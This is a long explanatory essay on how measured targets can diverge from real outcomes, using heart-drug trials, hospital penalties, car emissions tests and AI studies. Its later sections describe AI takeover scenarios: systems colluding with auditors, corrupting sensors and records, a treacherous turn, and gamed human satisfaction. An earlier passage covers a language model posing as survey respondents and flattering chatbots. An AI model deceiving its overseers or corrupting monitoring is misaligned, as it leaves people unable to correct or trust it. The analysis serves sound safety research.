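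The programmers themselves recorded how long each task took, so the true times were self-reports too. But doing that is much easier than judging how long the task would have taken without AI, and Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings. The estimate of the slowdown was imprecise, with a range from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) later said it considered people's poor estimates a more robust finding than the slowdown.

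That was a good judgement, because the slowdown probably didn't last. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. The real gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of programmers said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Timing had been the more objective measure, but it became unreliable because programmers liked AI too much to work without it.

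METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven people claimed a gain in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

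By 2026, the programmers were probably right that AI made them faster, but not about how much. There is no sign that anyone tried to cause their original error, a difference of 39 percentage points between belief and measurement. This matters for the test because if ordinary misjudgement can produce such a gap, the gap doesn't by itself show that an AI system has learned to deceive people.

### Surveys without people

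The ratings described so far came from people or from simulations that the researchers knew about. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in the journal *PNAS* that a language model could secretly take online surveys. His program took on a persona with an age, an income and a place to live, and gave answers to match. It paused as if reading and made typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that survey companies use to catch careless or automated respondents.

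A completed survey cost about five cents, while a human respondent might be paid $1.50. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election, because those polls were close. Raising the average satisfaction score in a survey of 1,500 people from 6 to 7 out of 10 would require adding 500 false responses, even if every one were a 10.

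This is misreporting, and it is easy because an invented respondent, unlike an invented citizen, does not have to match other records. It would be harder if the survey company sampled from a list of real addresses and sent somebody to the door. Westwood showed that machines can pose as respondents but did not measure how many already do.

### Training that flatters less

Developers have several ways to weaken the link between pleasing people and being rewarded. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address a known problem with training a model to score higher with a preference model. A better judge's score rises at first, then falls while the preference model's score keeps climbing. To limit this, the researchers assume that the preference model could be wrong by a certain amount. They then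 choose a policy, or way of answering, that limits the worst possible regret, meaning how far it could fall short of the best policy available if the true scores were known.

Suppose a preference model scores two answers to a question 1.0 and 0.8. Ordinary training pushes the model towards always giving the first. If the preference model has underrated the second by 0.5, that answer's true score is 1.3, and always giving the first has a regret (the shortfall from the best answer's true score) of 0.3. A model that gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% has an average regret of at most 0.21, whichever answer was underrated by 0.5. If the possible error is smaller than the 0.2 difference between the scores, the method always picks the first answer.

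In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the score from the better judge peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 with two standard methods. But the judge was another AI model, so the result shows that training can exploit a weak proxy less, as measured by a stronger one, not that anyone was better off.

The hindsight training in the simulated shop slightly reduced flattery elsewhere. On a standard test of how far a model's answers shift to suit the user's stated preferences, the original model scored 0.685, the copy trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the copy trained with hindsight 0.667. Truthfulness improved more clearly. Across four tests of whether models make things up, the hindsight copy averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original.

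OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. None of its pre-launch tests had measured flattery, and afterwards it promised to block future launches over worrying behaviour even if user comparisons looked good. For GPT-5, released that August, it scored sample conversations for flattery and used the scores in training. It reported that flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to draw out excessive agreement. However, a model trained on a flattery score might learn to stop complimenting users while still agreeing with everything they say.

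OpenAI acknowledged that reducing flattery can lower user satisfaction. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that the new model felt cold, and some described losing a friend. Some users may have had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o, such as its writing style. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers.

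## What does a gap between target and outcome look like when both are measured?

In the simulated shop, the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Elsewhere, someone has to measure the outcome separately from the target, which usually costs more and takes longer. Medical researchers have a lot of experience measuring outcomes this way, often with deaths as the outcome.

A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years, while a portable monitor can count a patient's irregular heartbeats in a day. The heartbeat count is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Deaths, strokes and loss of sight are hard endpoints, outcomes that matter to patients in themselves. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates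 that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition used.

### The heart drugs

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Fleming and DeMets (1996) note in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that these beats are associated with almost four times the risk of death from heart problems. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well, and American regulators approved them for patients with severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

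The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it met its target of suppressing the patient's arrhythmia. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), it did for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and the researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to the drug or a placebo.

In 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. They had assigned 432 people to encainide and 425 to its placebo, and 323 to flecainide and 318 to its placebo. The final counts, after an average of ten months, were:

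| Group | Patients | Deaths from irregular rhythms | Other heart deaths | Other deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 43 | 17 | 3 | 63 (8.3%) |
| Placebo | 743 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that tracked only those would have missed the harm. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen the irregular beats disappear but struggled to notice the harm, since the expected number of deaths among them was 0.7 without the drugs and 1.7 with them.

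A later part of the trial found a higher risk of death with moricizine too. These results apply to people who have had a heart attack and have few or no symptoms from their extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have wrongly applied them to patients with different heart conditions.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do before it can replace the real outcome in a trial. It must predict the outcome. And once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

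> risk of the outcome, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of the outcome, given the surrogate alone

(*Informed decision-making* gives the original version, which uses the rate at which patients reach the outcome at each moment.) For the heart drugs, the condition means that patients with the same number of extra beats should be equally likely to die, whether or not they take flecainide. The drugs did not meet the condition because they also affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats didn't measure.

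Correlation is a much weaker requirement. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that even a perfect correlation within each group of a trial can give the wrong answer about whether a treatment helps. Suppose that each extra beat per hour adds exactly 0.5 percentage points to the risk of death among untreated patients, and 1 point among treated patients. Untreated patients average 10 beats and have a 5% risk. The drug cuts the average to 6 beats, but the risk is now 6%. The drug raises the risk of death while reducing the beats, even though the beats predict the risk perfectly within each group. Prentice's condition rules this out by requiring the relationship to be the same in both groups.

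The two shop chatbots failed the same requirement, since similar ratings went with much worse purchases for one of them.

Cholesterol can work as a surrogate for health under one treatment and fail under another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of older drugs, diets and other treatments that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin, a newer drug, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Hormone therapy after the menopause also lowers cholesterol, but Baker and Kramer note that a randomised trial found it increased heart problems.

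A good record with old treatments doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will work for a new one. Checking requires measuring the outcome too, which often nobody has done. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* looked at 37 surrogates used in British decisions about cancer treatments. Eleven had evidence from randomised trials that effects on the surrogate were associated with effects on the outcome. Twelve rested on clinical opinion, and seven had no supporting evidence.

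### Did hospitals let patients die to avoid a penalty?

In 2010 the US Congress decided to penalise hospitals whose Medicare patients were readmitted too often within 30 days of leaving. The penalties began in October 2012, first for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and can now take up to 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. *Mandated report* (2018), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that readmission rates fell between 2010 and 2016 by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia. They fell by an average of 0.7 points for conditions without a penalty.

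A hospital can reduce readmissions by treating people better or by turning them away when they return. A 2017 study raised concerns about the second possibility. HealthExec's *Physicians alarmed by data showing readmissions program increased mortality* reports that the share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days had risen from 7.2% to 8.6%, and the share who died within a year had risen from 31.3% to 36.3%.

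*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) then examined 8.3 million hospital stays in four successive periods. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the law, by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. The rise in pneumonia deaths also sped up. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as we would expect if hospitals were refusing people who needed a bed.

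But counts of deaths after discharge leave out everyone who dies in hospital. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) counted both groups in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*. Between 2006 and 2014, pneumonia deaths in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0%, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The combined rate stayed at about 13.2%, so much of the apparent increase was a change in where and when people died. For heart failure, the combined rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, but deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007, three years before the law, and the trend didn't change significantly when Congress announced the penalties or when they began. Wadhera and colleagues also found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission after the penalties started.

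Heart failure patients in hospital had probably become sicker as well. MedPAC found that first admissions for heart failure fell by 14% per person between 2010 and 2016, as doctors treated milder cases elsewhere. If a hospital used to admit 100 patients, of whom 12 died, and stops admitting the 14 who were in no danger of dying, its death rate rises from 12% to 14% even though the number of deaths is still 12.

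*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) used a better comparison, between hospitals that were more and less likely to face the penalty, and found fewer deaths from heart attacks where the penalty was more likely. Gupta adds in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* that the penalty had no meaningful effect on deaths from heart failure or pneumonia. The evidence that the penalty killed people is therefore weak, though Congress applied it nationwide in a way that made a very strong study impossible.

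There are better grounds for doubting the fall in readmissions. Gupta attributes about half of it to better care and the rest to hospitals becoming choosier about which returning patients they admitted. Many hospitals also put returning patients under "observation", which can mean staying in a hospital bed without being formally admitted. MedPAC had concluded that these stays offset only a small share of the fall. When Sabbatini and colleagues (2022) counted them too, the fall for the penalised conditions shrank from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66, slightly less than the 0.76 for other conditions, according to Fierce Healthcare. Ziedan and Kaestner go further in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (2021), arguing that the penalty had little effect on readmissions.

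### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2012) linked Americans' ratings of their doctors to later death records. The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The most satisfied patients also spent about 9% more on health care and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. One explanation is that doctors please patients by giving them the tests and drugs they ask for, some of which do harm.

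But seriously ill people see their doctors more often, and doctors may give them more time and attention, so illness could cause both the high ratings and the deaths. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic disease and self-reported health. When they left out the sickest patients, the difference in deaths grew, which counts somewhat against this objection. Still, a few survey questions can only roughly measure how close someone is to death.

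Xu and colleagues (2015) used the same national survey but separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from deaths that it can't. More satisfied patients had a significantly higher risk only of deaths that care can't prevent, which suggests that illness explains much of the result. Of the five questions that made up the satisfaction rating, only the one about whether the doctor spent enough time with the patient was significantly linked to deaths. More than half of the patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year.

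Other studies found the opposite pattern. Glickman and colleagues (2010) found that, among 25 American hospitals, those with more satisfied heart attack patients had lower death rates, though patients who died could not be surveyed. Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that good patient experience mostly went with safer and more effective care. An experiment in which researchers randomly chose which doctors to pay by their ratings would be much more informative than any of these studies.

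### Cars that passed the test

A new car's official carbon dioxide figure comes from a laboratory test on rollers. In 2009 the European Union set carmakers an average target of 130 grams per kilometre for 2015, with fines for missing it. The real figure is easy to work out, because burning a litre of petrol always releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, collected fuel records from drivers' websites, company fuel cards and magazines, and compared them with the official figures:

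| Year of new car | On-road emissions above the official figure |
|---|---|
| 2001 | about 8% |
| 2011 | about 25% |
| 2013 | 38% |
| 2014 | 40% |
| 2015 | 42% |
| 2017 | 39% |

These numbers come from successive editions of the ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road*, which used slightly different data, so small changes between years mean little, but the long rise in the gap is clear. The official average fell 30%, from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015. Adding the gap gives a real-world average of roughly 184 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a fall of about 8%.

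A test that leaves out air conditioning will always understate emissions, and a constant gap would have been less of a problem. But the gap grew because carmakers learned to do well on the test. They could legally charge the battery beforehand, pump up the tyres and choose a light version of the car. They also added technology, such as engines that stop at red lights, that saved more fuel in the test than on the road. Most of this was gaming rather than faking results, because the cars did emit that little in the laboratory.

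The EU brought in a more realistic test from 2017. In a 2024 analysis of German fuel records, the ICCT found that the gap grew from about 8% for cars from 2018 to 14% for cars from 2022. The early gap may have been small partly because carmakers had a temporary reason to want high test figures. The EU planned to define its 2025 targets as percentage cuts from their 2021 results. In 2018 the European Commission reported evidence that some carmakers were testing cars with flat batteries and with the stop-start system switched off.

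New cars in Europe now also carry meters that record how much fuel they burn. The Commission's first results, published in 2024 for about 600,000 cars registered in 2021, showed that petrol cars emitted 24% more than their official figure and diesels 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times their official figure, mainly because the test assumed that people would drive on electricity far more than they do. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated from later data that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted almost five times their official figure. Carmakers collect much of the meter data, but it can be checked against drivers' fuel receipts.

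### An AI that reads mammograms

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) describes one of the few large randomised trials of AI in medicine. About 106,000 Swedish women had a breast scan. For half of them, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common.

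The detection rate is a surrogate, and it has a weakness. Researchers can't count cancers that nobody has found, so they calculate it from the cancers that screening found and the ones that appeared before the next screening:

> detection rate = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + found between screenings)

With AI, screening found 338 cancers and 82 appeared later, a detection rate of 80.5%. Without AI, screening found 262 and 93 appeared later, a rate of 73.8%. Some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and finding more of those raises the rate without helping anyone. If AI had found its 76 extra cancers but 93 had still appeared later, the rate would have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement could therefore have come from harmless cancers.

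The cancers that appeared between screenings are better evidence, because women usually discover them through symptoms. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Still, the trial gives good reason to think AI didn't make screening much worse, even though it greatly reduced the radiologists' workload.

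The trial has no results on deaths, and it may never be able to show whether AI prevents them. If 5 in every 1,000 women in the trial would die of breast cancer within ten years without AI, that would be about 265 deaths in each group. If AI prevented 5% of those deaths, the AI group would have 13 fewer, but chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 23.

### How people found the gaps

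| Case | Difference between target and outcome | How people checked | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs | Irregular beats suppressed, deaths more than doubled | Randomised trial, four years after flecainide's approval | Established |
| Readmissions | Fewer readmissions, possibly more deaths | Comparisons over time and between hospitals | Mostly dissolved for deaths, disputed for readmissions |
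| Patient satisfaction | Higher ratings, possibly more deaths | Surveys linked to death records | Probably due largely to illness |
| Car emissions | Official figure fell 30%, real one about 8% | Drivers' fuel records, over about a decade | Established |
| Mammograms with AI | More cancers found, effect on deaths unknown | Randomised trial | No gap found so far |

The readmissions dispute was about which patients to count and what would have happened to them without the penalty. Nobody doubted the death records, but accurate records alone can't settle those questions. The gap was easier to measure for cars, because the official figure and the fuel records described the same thing in the same units.

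Even the heart drugs' effect on deaths would probably not have been noticeable in national statistics. If all 200,000 people who took them in a year had faced the same extra risk as the trial patients, about 10,000 more Americans would have died over ten months, and that estimate is almost certainly too high. About 1.8 million Americans died every ten months at the time, so the total would have risen by about 0.5%. A bad influenza winter can add more than that.

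## Which "looks fine" scenarios predict a gap, and when?

Some of the failures that AI researchers describe would kill billions of people, while others would kill nobody. In one of the most detailed scenarios, nobody dies until the very end. So whether a gap should appear depends on the scenario and how far it has progressed.

### Slow loss through proxies

In the slow scenario of *What failure looks like*, people steer society by easily measured proxies that gradually stop matching what they want. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, expects reported security, healthcare statistics, life satisfaction and GDP to look great in such a world because AI systems work to raise those numbers. Meanwhile, the gap between how things appear and how they are keeps growing.

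An AI system rewarded for a low death rate could make healthcare statistics look great by hiding deaths or by preventing them. Hiding them would create a gap between reported and actual deaths, but if preventing them is easier, people really will live longer.

Clarke considers four ways this world could turn out. In the worst, people become so weak compared with AI that they slowly die out, as some insects are now. In another, AI has cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. The other two are better than today. In one, people keep some influence over a future in which their values are one force among many. In the other, they live quite worthwhile lives because they kept correcting the proxies. Death rates rise only if people are dying out, and would be the lowest in history in the world of virtual realities.

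Readers of the original post have also disagreed about whether daily life would get worse. In an online discussion at the end of 2019, one reader pictured everyone leading a great life, better from day to day than life now, but with little control over the future. The reader had described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, all of whom had instead imagined lives worse than today's. Christiano's view is closer to the happier picture. He thinks AI would probably still make people richer in absolute terms, but that they would lose some of their share of influence over the future. On that reading, there is no reason to expect more deaths.

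Clarke compares the scenario with the spread of farming, which arguably made life worse for thousands of years. Farmers lived closer together, caught more diseases, worked harder and ate worse. But they also became far more numerous than hunter-gatherers and displaced them, so a census would have shown healthy growth. The evidence for decline comes from ancient skeletons, and researchers still argue about how to interpret it.

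The colonisation of New Zealand is a closer comparison. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. By 1872 the British had a large influence over the country's future. Population figures did show that something was wrong. Historians usually put the Māori population at around 100,000 in 1769, and the 1896 census counted about 42,000. But new diseases caused much of that fall, and would have killed many Māori even if the British had never bought any land. Land records were a better measure of the loss of control. In 1848 alone, the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money.

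A critic on the online forum LessWrong doubted that this kind of failure would get very far, because people usually try a new tool on everything and stop using it where it gives silly answers. The critic's example was George Dantzig, a mathematician who invented a method for solving optimization problems with many constraints and used it to plan his own diet. The first diet it produced included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to eating sensibly. The critic also saw no sign of the scenario in 2019, although machine learning was already widespread, and asked why ease of measurement should matter more than AI's other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data.

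Supporters replied that AI would probably overcome its other weaknesses. They also pointed out that Dantzig could refuse to drink the vinegar, whereas an automated system may act before anyone checks its plan. One cited as evidence the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who blames social media algorithms for making users more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. That claim is disputed, and the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users is a clearer example of an AI system learning to please people against their interests. But OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days, as the critic would have expected.

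Another reply was that the scenario only applies once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, so history contains no real precedent. This answers the objection about Dantzig, but it makes the scenario much harder to test, because if nothing has to go badly wrong before then, low death rates today are little evidence against it.

### A story in which the hard data are true

In 2021 Christiano wrote a longer story in which society handles AI well and still loses everything. He expected society to be less competent than in the story and the outcome to be less bad.

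In the story, AI systems run factories, warehouses and investment funds, and design new AI systems. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up. Soon the designs are too complicated for people to evaluate directly, so people judge them by results, such as whether the products sell and whether their own savings grow.

Some of the AI systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city as long as the enemy also corrupts the city's communications to make everything there seem fine.

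People fix these problems by waiting for the outcome, much as researchers did with the chatbot in the simulated shop. If a fraud comes to light a year later, they penalise the system responsible. They use satellites to check what a city reports, and a hundred other cameras can see anyone who tampers with one. The AI systems learn that they need a good report today and nothing that looks suspicious next year.

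For a long time this works. Drones could once steal, kidnap and extort without anyone knowing who sent them, but new rules and surveillance make attacks traceable. Nobody fully understands the rules, but people know that the rules and the treaties between countries work because no one is dying. People live in beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier in every way they can measure, while the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories.

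At this stage there is no gap between the official figures and reality. A demographer who visited every cemetery in the country would confirm the official death rate. Measures of capital and energy would also be accurate, and would show an enormous boom. Some people are frightened, and for a while AI watchdogs tell them which developments are dangerous. But a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always produce one, so people eventually can't tell real warnings from false ones and stop listening.

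In this scenario, the sensors fail only at the end, when machines sabotage or destroy them, seize the data centres and permanently replace the records with good news. The machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano thinks everyone else would either die as a side effect or live on, content but powerless, with a tiny fraction of the machines' resources.

By this stage the same machines control the ratings, the death register and the satellite images, and all three show good news. Billions of people might be dead without any two records disagreeing. Hard indicators would have given true information for years and then suddenly stopped. Christiano's story has roughly three years between a slightly strange world and runaway progress, though he thought it could take thirty.

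### Could machines corrupt every sensor unnoticed?

This ending requires the machines to take over a huge number of instruments without an early failure giving them away. Christiano doubts they would manage it soon. In another discussion, he argued that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages, which would leave hints a weaker AI could recognise. People could then penalise the behaviour before it went further. He expects this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

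His median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe altogether. If they didn't, he thought they would probably prevent the crudest failures, such as corrupted sensors and mass killing, for what would feel like a long time. He expected events to move very fast by then, so that period might last only about a year.

The protection sensors give depends on how independent they are. Suppose a machine has to corrupt 100 cameras, and people notice 2% of attempts. If it has to attack each camera separately, the chance that nobody notices is 0.98^100, or about 13%. But if all 100 run the same software, one attack might corrupt them all, and the chance that nobody notices is 98%.

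In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a range of ways an AI system could earn rewards it doesn't deserve, from flattering the people who evaluate it, through falsifying records, to taking away people's power to correct it. Half-measures usually backfire, because people discover them and give the system a low reward. The system may then learn to behave well, or to misbehave only where nobody will find out. Christiano said he didn't know which was more likely.

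For this reason he doesn't expect AI systems to move steadily from small deceptions to large ones, so statisticians may have no such trend to extrapolate. But he thought that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance. If he is right, the early warning would come from researchers who test AI systems, while the death rate was still good.

### Rich without influence, or poor

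A society can also lose control without any deception. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the army, much of the pressure to look after people disappears. Companies and countries that refuse to hand over work to AI lose to those that hand it over. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-rich states as a partial precedent, since a government funded by oil has less need to listen to its citizens.

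What happens to living standards depends on two numbers:

> people's income = total output × people's share of it

Suppose AI makes total output ten times larger. If people's share of it falls from nearly 100% to 20%, their income doubles. If their share falls to 4%, their income drops by 60%. GDP per person rises tenfold in both cases.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a society in which people stay rich but lose influence. People may live on dividends, welfare payments or a basic income. Crime and low-level corruption may fall, and public services may improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft and explain laws. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the quality of life might never fall below today's level.

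The good news in surveys and death registers would be accurate, so a gap in deaths might never appear. Humans' loss of influence would show only in measures of that influence, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and businesses might stop supplying people who have little to spend. Goods that need a lot of resources would become more expensive first, and some necessities might later become unavailable. Meanwhile, AI would make other things cheap and plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues mention virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind.

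The scenario that predicts a gap most clearly is one where people have cheap entertainment and pleasant drugs but can't afford proper food or heating. They might give high satisfaction ratings, but more of them would die.

Other figures would probably change before the death rate. National energy use would keep rising as AI used more, but households would use less. An analyst who separated household electricity from the total might therefore notice the problem years before the death rate rose. Household use can also fall because people insulate their homes, so the analyst would want to look at prices too. Births might fall as families found it harder to afford children. The extra deaths would probably begin among the poorest people, and could go unnoticed in a national average for a while.

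People who lose their jobs to AI could still avoid absolute disempowerment. A government could guarantee everyone food, housing and energy with only a small part of a much larger economy. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. That is a good reason to worry about how long the guarantee would last, but we can't predict from it when deaths would start to rise.

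Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity would gradually cede control to it and die out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. In most of those cases, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

Falling births couldn't cause extinction by 2050. Even if nobody had a child after 2030, most people alive in 2030 would still be alive 20 years later. For everyone to die by 2050, deaths would have to rise from around 60 million a year to an average of more than 400 million a year over those two decades. If people could still count deaths, the rise this forecast predicts would be almost impossible to miss.

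### Sudden betrayal

Part II of *What failure looks like* begins with developers trying many versions of an AI system and keeping the ones that perform well. A version that seeks influence for its own ends would also perform well, because that is how it would gain influence. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining power.

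At first these systems are useful. They earn money for their owners, recommend sensible policies and try to help people feel happy. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might steal its customers' money, or an automated police system might resist when officials try to shut it down. People would learn from such failures, but if they became good at stopping small ones, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more.

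In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. He expects the disaster to cause a lot of obvious destruction and to come when people are already in difficulty, perhaps during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption pushes others into situations they weren't trained for, and those fail too. Some stop behaving well because doing so no longer benefits them.

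Death rates and satisfaction ratings would both be good before the disaster and terrible after it, so a search for a gap between them would find nothing. Small failures would be better evidence, but accident investigators would be more likely than demographers to recognise them.

Christiano also describes a bloodless version. A general gives an order and the automated army ignores it. The government panics and tries to respond, but its other institutions ignore it too. No one has to die, so death records might never show that anything had happened.

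*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how accurate safety figures could make people overconfident. In this scenario, driverless cars have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and military robots aim more precisely and kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from years of real data that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, where it behaves perfectly, and they let it out. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop cooperating.

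The accident figures in this story are hard indicators, and nobody has falsified or gamed them, but they cover only weaker machines. A treacherous AI would probably reduce road deaths as reliably as a trustworthy one while it was weak, so another ten years of falling road deaths wouldn't help to tell the two apart.

Some critics argue that today's language models don't fit Bostrom's story, because their helpfulness seems to come from their training rather than from a plan to strike later. That may be true, but road deaths can't settle the argument, since both sides expect them to fall.

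Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this by giving good answers and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The sponsor's satisfaction rating would then be perfect, and if the AI kept the sponsor fed and healthy, there would be no death to show that something was wrong.

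### Worlds that people choose because they look good

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a thought experiment in which an AI designs future worlds and people inspect each one as thoroughly as they like, then choose the best. An evil AI could design a world that passed every inspection but hid terrible suffering in some part too complicated for the inspectors to understand. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

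A thorough enough search for the highest-scoring future will find futures that pass every inspection but are terrible, even without an evil designer or any designer at all. Suppose one future in a thousand is good, and one in a billion is a siren world, a terrible future that scores higher than any good one. A search through 10,000 random futures would find about ten good ones and almost certainly no siren worlds. A search through a trillion would find about a billion good ones and a thousand siren worlds, and one of the siren worlds would score highest.

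Armstrong's remedy is to search less. People could take the first future that seemed good enough, or choose only among a limited number of realistic ones. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions give about 33.5 million possible futures, few enough that a siren world is unlikely to be among them.

One reader objected that Armstrong hadn't shown that a world with a very high score was less likely to be good than one with an ordinary score. Making people happy might often be the easiest way to make them look happy, and a siren world has to maintain both the suffering and the means of hiding it. Armstrong replied that the proportion of siren worlds mattered less than whether the search included any. His conclusion still depends on how high siren worlds score compared with the best good worlds, which nobody knows.

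If the inspectors checked death rates before choosing, the world they chose would have very low death rates, and the figures would probably be accurate. The same goes for births, energy use or anything else they thought to check. A gap could appear only in something they didn't check. Death rates would therefore be more useful for testing a world people had chosen for its satisfaction ratings alone than one they had chosen for both its ratings and its death rates.

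### When machines keep the records

In Christiano's 2021 story, people trust the treaties because nobody is dying. One reader asked how they could know that, since most of us already rely on the news to learn what happens in other countries. Nearly all the mortality evidence in this section so far depends on someone being able to count deaths.

Automation makes it easier to produce a false count, because no clerk or doctor has to go along with it and none can later remember the truth. Separate offices also offer less protection if they all use the same AI model. A flaw in the model could corrupt the records of both the pension office and the school system, even if they have different managers.

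Having AI systems monitor each other doesn't fully solve this. Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the detecting and correcting of other AI systems' bad behaviour, because people will be too slow and will understand too little. He doesn't think that is bad in itself, since trustworthy AI systems also keep the others in check in good futures. But an official who asks one AI system whether another has reported deaths correctly gains little if both share the same fault.

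People could still check some things by hand. Suppose a country of 100 million people officially registers a million deaths in a year, or 1% of its population. A hundred interviewers who each visited ten households a day could reach 20,000 households, with about 50,000 people, in 20 working days. If the register were right, they would expect to hear of about 500 deaths in the past year, and chance would typically move that number by about 22. If the register had left out a fifth of all deaths, they would expect about 625, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce.

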